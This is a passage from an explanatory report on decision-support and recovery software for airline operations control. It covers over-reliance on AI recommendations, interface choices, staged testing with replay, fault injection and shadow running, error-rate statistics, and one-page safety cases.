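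In the recommendation group, three pilots ignored the program's list and started from their own options. Two of them thought of the traffic, and nobody else in the group did. This fits the San Antonio case, where the pilots who had to draw their own routes accepted the poor route least often.

The program still influenced pilots when it gave no recommendations. It highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, one of the better choices. Many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe, and one said it was why they looked at Hanover.

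Some pilots changed the program's criteria until it recommended the airport they already favoured, then took the recommendation as confirmation. Controllers could easily do the same with a solver. If a controller shortens the minimum turnaround time until the solver produces her preferred plan, the result is no evidence that ground staff can turn the aircraft around that fast.

### Whether explanations help

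Vendors such as Jeppesen ForeFlight promise to show the reasoning behind each option. An Ohio State University study suggests that this may do little to help people notice a bad one. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on a simulated patient-monitoring task. In each of ten cases, participants judged how likely the patient was to need emergency care. Depending on the case, they had no AI help, a predicted percentage risk, notes pointing out the relevant patient data, or both.

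Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to those who weren't. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) reports that more accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones made it worse by more than 100%.

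The percentages are changes in a score based on participants' ratings, so the second figure doesn't mean that every decision was wrong. Suppose that, without AI, participants rated emergency patients an average of 3 points higher than the others. A 50% improvement would widen that gap to 4.5 points. A drop of more than 100% would make the gap negative, meaning that participants worried more about the stable patients than about those in danger. The score in this example is a simplified illustration, and Ohio State News doesn't give the study's formula.

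The notes had very little effect on the ratings, even when the data they pointed to did not support the prediction. The program displayed its prediction as a solid red bar, and Rayo said the bar "swept everything else away". A controller might respond the same way to a plan with a large green "98% confidence" and a paragraph of reasoning below it.

An airline shouldn't expect the same percentages. Most participants were undergraduates, while controllers usually have years of experience and can phone an airport when something seems odd. The participants also rated one patient at a time rather than choosing a plan for a network. The more useful finding is that neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better in every case, so an airline can't predict how a controller and a tool will perform together by testing them separately.

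### Rejecting suggestions at an airline

People turn down recommendations in real operations. Aerospace America reports that Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions from Flyways, a routing program, during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The program alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they plan a route, such as a small change that would save seven minutes.

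The acceptance rate is encouraging because it shows that dispatchers did not approve everything the program offered, but it doesn't show whether they rejected the right suggestions. Dispatchers can also easily ignore an improvement to a route that already works, whereas a controller who rejects a recovery plan for 40 flights needs another plan and may have only minutes to find one.

### Choosing an interface

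An airline can have the tool recommend one plan, rank several, criticise the controller's own plan, or supply information that helps the controller make one.

A single recommendation is the simplest to use and the easiest to accept by default. A ranked list gives the controller a choice, but every option can share the same fault. The program in the Hamburg scenario offered up to three airports, and most pilots still chose the first without thinking about traffic. Similarly, a list of recovery plans would not help a controller catch the error if every plan used the same missing crew, even on different flights.

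Layton and colleagues suggest showing the best option of each kind, such as one route north of a storm and one south of it. An airline's tool could show one plan that uses a reserve crew, one that delays the flight and one that cancels it. They also warn that people may fixate on the options they see and miss a better one.

Sortable tables are another version of the same idea. Skywise (2026) has added one to its flight-planning software, which lets dispatchers sort several routes by fuel burn or distance. The software calculates each route in full, so dispatchers no longer have to compare estimates. But sorting by one column may encourage them to reject a route for a single weakness, as several pilots did in the San Antonio case.

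With a critique, the controller makes a plan and the program flags problems in it. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues developed this approach after the flight-planning experiments, in work that Smith lists in *Personal favorites from our work at OSU*. They used it to help blood bank staff identify antibodies in blood samples, and published an evaluation in 1999. At an airline, a controller might assign the Chicago crew to the 17:00 from Denver, and the program would show a warning that nobody has confirmed the crew's arrival.

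With this design, the controller thinks about the situation before the program responds, so she may notice a problem that the program misses. But if the program flags no problem, she could wrongly take that as approval. We found no test of this design in an airline control centre.

Support for the controller's own reasoning would work more like the continuous display in the pilot study. On a normal afternoon, it could show how many reserve crews each base has left, which aircraft have time to spare and which crews are close to their duty limits. When a storm closes Chicago, the controller already knows where she has room to act. This suits the habit of looking for problems early, which Fogaça and colleagues observed. The main weakness of this approach is that preparation doesn't always fit the event. Pilots in the study had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, so their plans were of little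 use when Hamburg closed and they had time to decide.

| Interface | How a bad plan can get through | Effect on decision time |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | The controller rejects the alternatives and falls back on it | Quick to accept, but checking it properly takes extra time; Layton and colleagues report no decision times |
| Ranked options | All the options share a false record or leave out the same fact | After an engine failure, pilots decided about 85 seconds sooner than with no AI; no clear saving in the other two emergencies |
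| Critique of the controller's plan | The program finds no fault because it has the same false record | The controller must first make a plan; no airline measurement found |
| Support for the controller's reasoning | Highlights draw attention to the wrong problem | After an engine failure, pilots decided about 99 seconds sooner than with no AI; no clear saving in the other two emergencies |
| Continuous support, then ranked options | The controller takes a matching recommendation as independent confirmation | About 119 seconds sooner than with no AI after an engine failure, and 82 seconds sooner than with recommendations alone in a medical emergency |

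The times in seconds come from Zhang and colleagues, and the evidence for the 85-second and 82-second savings is weak by the usual statistical standard. Timing also started only when the pilot turned to the program to deal with the emergency, so continuous support looks faster partly because pilots did some of the work before anything went wrong. A controller in the sixth hour of a storm may have no quiet period to prepare.

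A critique would probably take the longest. Suppose a controller needs four minutes to plan one change and 30 seconds to read the response. Forty changes would take three hours. If she does this only for the six changes that are hardest to undo, and spends one minute on each of the other 34, the total is about an hour.

For most airlines, it seems sensible to show ranked options when a change is easy to undo, and otherwise to have the controller write down her own choice before she sees the solver's plan. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this kind of delay reduced over-reliance, although users disliked it. One of their pilots compared it to good cockpit practice, in which a captain asks for the first officer's opinion before giving his own.

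Airlines with enough staff could have one controller look at the solver's plan while another sketches a solution without seeing it, and then have them compare the results. This takes more staff time but adds little delay. It works best if the second controller also gets her facts from a different source, such as a call to the airport.

### What a controller needs to see to reject a plan

In interviews after the pilot study, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the program had taken into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. Controllers probably have similar questions, so a screen should show what the plan depends on before it shows the reasons the plan is good.

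The table shows what such a screen might contain for the Denver flight at 15:45. The details are invented, and all times are Denver time.

| Item | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | The crew from Chicago flies the 17:00 to Seattle. Denver's reserve crew leaves on another flight at 16:10. |
| Age of the records | Crew position: "Denver", taken from the schedule. Last observed at check-in in Chicago, 3 hours 40 minutes ago. |
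| Unconfirmed crews | 1 of the 2 crews in this change |
| Constraints relaxed | Denver should keep one reserve crew until 20:00. This plan leaves none. |
| What would make the plan fail | The crew from Chicago is not at the gate by 16:30. No other crew in Denver can take the flight. |
| Not considered | Queues for deicing |
| Last chance to change it | 16:00, when the reserve crew boards |
| Next-best plan | The reserve crew flies the 17:00, and the other flight leaves 70 minutes late. |

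A controller could read this in under a minute and see that the plan uses Denver's last reserve crew and depends on two pilots nobody has seen since Chicago. If she knows about the snow there, she has a good reason to call them and 15 minutes to do it. The last row makes rejecting the plan practical by showing her an alternative and its consequences.

The solver and a crew database that separates observations from forecasts can supply most of these items. The software can find what would make the plan fail by rerunning it with later arrival times until a flight has no crew.

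Six pilots in the diversion study complained of too much information, and one pointed out that a report of good visibility at an airport was no help. The Denver screen should therefore omit recent, confirmed records. It should reserve red for facts that could stop the flight, because the Hamburg scenario showed that a harmless red cell can lead people to make a worse choice. The screen would be better without an overall confidence score, or at least with one smaller than the warning about the unconfirmed crew.

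If the system wrongly marks a record as confirmed, the screen still won't show the error, so controllers also need time to phone crews and airports. An airline that judges controllers by how many recommendations they accept, or how fast, would discourage those calls.

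## Testing the tool before it is trusted

Before testing a recovery tool, an airline has to decide what counts as a failure. It can then test the tool in five stages: replaying past disruptions, planting faults in the data, running the tool beside live operations without letting it act, having controllers use it in an exercise, and widening the tool's authority step by step.

### What to measure

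Four measures cover most of what matters for silent errors.

The *share of plans executable as issued* is the number of plans that staff could carry out without editing them, divided by the number the tool issued. A plan with 40 changes fails if one of its crews is in the wrong city. The measure gives no partial credit because a plan with 39 correct changes out of 40 can still leave a flight without pilots.

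The airline should count *illegal assignments found after approval* per 1,000 audited assignments. If it divided by all assignments, an airline could score very well just because it audited very few.

*Silent errors per injected fault* is the share of planted faults that lead to a wrong plan with no warning. Suppose testers plant 200 faults. The tool or a check flags 120, 50 make no difference to the plan, and 30 produce a wrong plan that looks normal. The rate is 15%, or 20% if the 50 harmless faults are excluded, so a vendor should say which figure it is using.

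*Time to detection* runs from when a wrong plan appears until a person or program recognises the error. In the Denver example, detection took more than an hour, but the airline could have kept the reserve crew only if it had acted within about 15 minutes. The airline should therefore report how many errors staff found while they could still fix them. It should count errors found only in a later audit as failures rather than leave them out of the average.

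Vendors usually quote average savings, but an average doesn't show how bad the worst plans were, whether they were illegal, or whether anyone got a warning. A tool that saves $30,000 in each of 99 disruptions and costs an extra $600,000 in the hundredth still saves $23,700 on average. An illegal assignment can even raise the average, because a flight that leaves with an overtired crew costs less than a cancelled one.

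Airlines have long reported savings from decision-support systems. United Airlines introduced one in its control centre in August 1992. According to *System Operations Advisor*, it prevented more than 27,000 minutes of potential delays, worth $540,000, in six months.

*Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies, Duque and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account. It describes software that Google and Lufthansa developed together and that Swiss International Air Lines uses every day. Daily use is good evidence that controllers find the output workable. The software has saved €12 million, but the vast majority of that came from one of its two solvers, which reassigns aircraft overnight and saves money largely by using the most fuel-efficient aircraft more. The €12 million is therefore weak evidence of how well the other solver works, which repairs the schedule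 during a disruption.

### What public benchmarks leave out

The French operational research society, ROADEF, and the software company Amadeus ran a public competition on airline recovery in 2008 and 2009. Teams wrote programs that had ten minutes to repair aircraft rotations and passenger itineraries. Finalists received ten problems, called B, in September 2008, according to *Disruption Management for Commercial Aviation* by Afsar, Artigues and colleagues. The final ranking used these and eight more problems, called X.

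The results tables in *A Large Neighbourhood Search Heuristic for the Aircraft and Passenger Recovery Problem* (Bisaillon, Cordeau and colleagues, 2009) show that the nine finalists' programs failed to produce a feasible plan in 2 of 90 attempts on the B problems and 30 of 72 on the X problems. The X problems also had more aircraft and airport disruptions, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the gap.

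One program found the cheapest plan for eight of the ten B problems but no feasible plan for six of the eight X problems. An airline that compared only costs on the B problems would have had good reason to buy it. Amadeus chose the team behind it as a research partner despite these failures, because its method was fast and simple. In *The Value of the Challenge three years later*, Acuna-Agost, Boudia and Gabteni write that they guessed minor bugs had caused the failures.

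The competition's scores can't separate silent failures from visible ones, because an infeasible plan and no plan at all received the same penalty. Programs got no credit for detecting a wrong input. The problems were also simpler than an airline's. The problem statement, *ROADEF 2009 Challenge* by Palpant, Boudia and colleagues, leaves out all crew constraints and sets the same 30-minute minimum connection for every passenger. It applies airport limits to each clock hour, so four aircraft could leave between 07:40 and 08:10 at an airport limited to three departures an hour.

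ROADEF's *Challenge 2009 solution checker* (2008) lists eleven corrections to the official feasibility and cost checkers in June and July 2008, including one for a false error message about maintenance. An airline should therefore test its own legality checker on plans it knows to be legal or illegal, including some one minute on either side of each limit.

Newer benchmarks are less closely related to disruption recovery. *HeuriGym* (2025) includes 14 airline crew-pairing problems among its 218, but airlines build pairings well before the day of operations. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026) covers 180 general optimisation problems. Its organisers publish some instances for development but never score them, and they never publish the instances that decide the main ranking. An airline can usefully copy this rule by giving the vendor the records of some storms and keeping others for the test.

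### Five stages

The criteria in the last column are illustrations. Each airline would have to set its own from the harm that an error could do.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Example pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Whether the tool makes legal, executable plans from the records of the time | What those plans would have caused | On ten storms the vendor has not seen, no illegal assignments and 95% of plans executable as issued |
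| Fault injection | Which planted errors the tool and its checks miss | How often such errors occur, and faults that nobody thought of | No silent error that could put an illegal or unqualified crew in the air; under 5% for other faults |
| Shadow running | How the tool copes with live data | How staff respond, and how the tool's plans would change the records | Ten disrupted days that meet the replay criteria |
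| Joint exercise | Whether controllers stop bad plans in time | How they behave on an ordinary shift | Controllers with a deliberately poor version do no worse than those with no tool |
| Wider authority | What happens when the airline carries out the plans | Rare errors, until staff have carried out thousands of plans | No illegal assignment among 300 audited, spread over at least ten disrupted days |

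### Why replay flatters a tool

In a replay, the tool receives the records of a past disruption and proposes plans as if it were happening now. The easy way is to load the airline's archive, but staff have often corrected the archive since. In the Denver example, the database might have received these entries about the crew:

| Time of entry | What it recorded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Three days earlier | In Denver from 15:40 | Roster |
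| 12:05 | In Chicago at 12:05 | Check-in |
| 17:10 | Still in Chicago at 15:40 | Scheduler's correction |

If the testers load the archive, the tool reads the 17:10 correction and avoids the mistake. At 15:45 on the day, it would have had only the first two entries and would have assigned the crew.

To rebuild the record as it stood at 15:45, the airline needs to know when each fact applied and when the database received it. For each fact, testers take the latest entry that the database had received by 15:45. They do the same for weather forecasts, seat counts, duty rules and software settings. If the database overwrote its old values, backups and logs of incoming messages may fill some of the gaps. If they don't fill enough, the airline has to start saving regular copies and wait for the next storm to run the test. To check the rebuilt record, testers can run the software that was in use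 that day on it and see whether the output matches what controllers saw.

Testers can still use the corrected archive to check the tool's plans. The tool plans with what the database held at 15:45, and the testers compare the plan with the 17:10 correction.

Later events can also leak into a replay. *Dynamic Disruption Management in Airline Networks Under Airport Operating Uncertainty* reports that even partial, probabilistic estimates of future disruptions cut expected recovery costs by 1–2%, compared with reacting only to disruptions that have already happened. A tool that can read the evening's airport closures at noon has much better information, so hindsight alone could plausibly account for a saving of a few percent.

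If the airline cancelled a flight that the tool would have operated, even careful records can't show whether that flight would have waited two hours for deicing. Testers can simulate the flight with several deicing times, but the result depends on the times they choose. Peng and Li also point out in *RecovAir* that researchers often evaluate recovery methods on static snapshots of a disruption. In a real storm, the plan chosen at 14:00 changes the tool's options at 15:00.

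Replay is therefore better for finding a tool's defects than for showing that the tool is good. If the tool makes an illegal assignment from a correctly rebuilt record, that is a real defect, but if its plan has a low cost in replay, that cost is only an estimate.

### Planting faults

Replay includes only the errors that happened to occur. With fault injection, testers add chosen errors to a copy of the system and record the result. They should plant each fault where it would normally arise, such as in the crew database, rather than in the solver's input, so that they also test the checks in between.

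| Planted fault | Silent failure | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| A crew's recorded position is Denver, but it is still in Chicago | The plan uses the crew | The tool marks the position as unconfirmed and leaves the flight open |
| The tool has last month's duty rules | A newly illegal duty passes | The tool refuses to run because the rules have expired |
| One flight has no seat data | The tool treats the blank as an empty aircraft and books passengers onto it | The tool offers no seats on that flight |
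| A crew's flight history is missing | The tool treats the crew as available | The tool leaves the crew out until a scheduler confirms its status |
| Changes arrive at twice the highest rate on record | The plan uses positions that are hours old | The tool warns staff, then stops |

The example of missing flight history comes from AIRS.ACR, the research solver in *Disruption Management in Airline Operations*. If a crew is reported at an airport with no earlier flights, the solver treats it as having been there for an arbitrarily long time. That is reasonable for a crew starting work at its home base. But if a failed data transfer deleted the history of a crew that had just landed, the solver could treat that crew as ready to leave at once.

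The Lufthansa software needs a different test. Its disruption solver is allowed to cancel any future flight, so it can always return a plan. Davies and colleagues say that this helps users identify flights with inconsistent data. That works if a controller asks why the tool cancelled a flight, but she may not ask when a storm has already caused 80 other cancellations. Testers could enter a contradictory maintenance record for one aircraft and see whether anyone traces the resulting cancellation to it. About 20 developers worked on the software's data and interfaces and only five on its solvers, which suggests that testers should also spend much of their time on the data.

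Small faults matter as much as large ones, because a one-hour error like the one described earlier can pass unnoticed, while anyone would question a report time that is three days out. Testers should also plant faults in groups, because real errors cluster. The volume test has to run long enough for slowly growing totals to reach their limits. Comair's system failed when it reached a monthly limit, which an hour of heavy load might never have revealed.

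### Live data, then live people

During shadow running, the tool receives live data but can't change anything, and controllers don't see its plans. The software saves each plan before anyone knows how the day will turn out. Testers later compare the plans with check-in times and aircraft movements to see whether staff could have carried them out.

Shadow running does not show how errors compound. In the Denver example, the 16:15 run built on the false assignment. In shadow mode, the tool starts each run from a schedule that controllers have repaired, so its mistakes never carry over into its next plan. The airline should continue shadow running until it has covered enough disrupted days, because three calm months would provide little evidence of how the tool handles disruption.

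In the exercise, controllers work through a simulated storm with the tool, and a few of its plans contain planted errors. Ohio State News reports that the researchers advise testing people with good, mediocre and poor versions of a technology. Another group of controllers should handle the same storm without the tool.

The results will be imprecise because few airlines can spare many controllers. If 18 of 20 controllers stop a bad plan, the true rate could still be as low as about 70%. Controllers also know they are being tested. If two in ten test plans are bad, they will probably check plans more carefully than they would in daily work if only two in a hundred were bad.

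Once the airline starts carrying out the plans, it can observe their effects. It could begin with a decision that is easy to reverse, such as holding seats for passengers who will miss a connection, and toss a coin each morning to decide whether staff use the tool that day. Over enough days, this would show how the same desk performs with and without the tool, which replay cannot show. The Flight Safety Foundation paper also advises validating a model in each environment where it will be used, so good results in Denver aren't enough to approve the tool in Miami.

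### How many runs are enough

Suppose the tool makes a serious error in a share p of its plans. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no serious error in n runs is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any higher error rate would probably have shown itself. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. If the tool makes one serious error, the airline needs about 475 runs in total, with no further errors, to get back to a bound of 1%.

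Even a 1% rate of serious errors may be too high, because a tool that issues 200 plans on a storm day would then make two serious errors on average. The 1% bound after 300 apparently clean runs also assumes that testers recognise every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises to about 1.25%.

Runs from the same storm are not independent, because they share the same closed airports and many of the same false records. A rough correction is

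effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs per storm and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical.

| 300 runs with no serious error | Effective runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 300 | 1% |
| 30 from each of ten storms, r = 0.2 | 44 | 7% |
| 30 from each of ten storms, r = 1 | 10 | 26% |
| All from one storm, r = 1 | 1 | 95% |

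Testers can't estimate r from runs without errors, so they have to assume a value and state it.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. AIRS.ACR found a feasible plan in all 49 of its test runs, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 6% if the runs were independent. But the 49 runs covered only five problems. If repeated runs of the same problem add no information, the bound is about 45%. All five problems also have the same numbers of aircraft, airports and flights.

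An airline with six severe storms a year can't demonstrate an error rate of 1 in 1,000 on storm days by testing the tool alone, because collecting the 3,000 storms it would need would take 500 years. An independent check can help. Suppose the tool's error rate could be as high as 7%, and the check caught all of 300 varied planted errors, so that it might miss up to 1%. Then the share of plans that are wrong and still pass the check would be at most about 0.07 × 0.01 = 0.0007, or 1 in 1,400. This holds only if the planted errors resemble real ones and the check uses its own source of facts.

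### A one-page safety case

The results belong in a safety case short enough for a duty manager to read. The one below is invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the tool proposes reserve crews for Airbus A320 flights from Denver, an illegal or unqualified crew is no more likely to depart than under the present manual process. |
| Conditions | No more than 150 crew changes a day. Someone has observed each crew's position in the past two hours. The legality checker takes report times from the badge reader. A named scheduler approves each change. |
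| Evidence | Replay: 300 plans from ten storms, 96% executable and no illegal assignments; the upper bound for plans with an illegal assignment is 7% if r = 0.2. Faults: 300 planted, 9 silent errors, none leading to an illegal or unqualified crew. Shadow running: ten disrupted days, 95% of plans executable and no illegal assignments. Exercise: 18 of 20 controllers stopped the bad plan in time; with a poor version of the tool, controllers did no worse than those without it. |
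| Strongest objection | Every storm in the tests closed only one crew base. If two close together, as at Southwest in 2022, more records could be false at once than in any test. |
| Response | The tool stops when more than 20% of crews are unconfirmed. Nobody has tested whether it would stop early enough, so the tool may not act alone. |
| Owner and expiry | The head of crew scheduling; 12 months, or sooner if a listed change occurs. |

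Software should be able to measure the conditions wherever possible, because otherwise staff won't notice when the case stops applying. Someone who gains nothing from the purchase, such as a dispatcher or a union safety representative, should write the objection. An objection that the project team can fully answer in one line is probably not the strongest.

### What reopens the case

Evidence about one version of a tool, on one network and under one set of rules, may not apply after a change.

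| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New duty rule | Plans that passed as legal still are | Checker tests around the new limit, the outdated-rule fault, and replay under the new rule |
| Software or model update | Any earlier result | Every test that an earlier version failed, all planted faults, and a short shadow run |
| Merger | Each crew number identifies one person, and one labour agreement applies | All five stages, using the combined records |
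| New fleet | Qualifications, turnaround times and route approvals are complete | Faults in those records, then shadow running on the new fleet |

An airline merger can produce errors that are especially hard to notice. If both airlines have a pilot numbered 4417, a careless data transfer could give one pilot the other's qualifications, and each field would still look valid. New fleets are also risky in their first weeks, as American's Honolulu mistake showed.

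An update to a learned predictor counts as a change even if the code stays the same. The Flight Safety Foundation's contributors recommend version control, monitoring for gradual decline, scheduled reviews, and criteria for retraining or retiring a model. Conditions can also change gradually, with no single event to trigger a review. For example, an airline may add flights until 150 crew changes a day is normal.

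Vendors may offer an urgent fix during a storm. The airline can seldom repeat the tests in time, so it should usually keep the version it knows or switch to manual work, and install the fix after the schedule has recovered.
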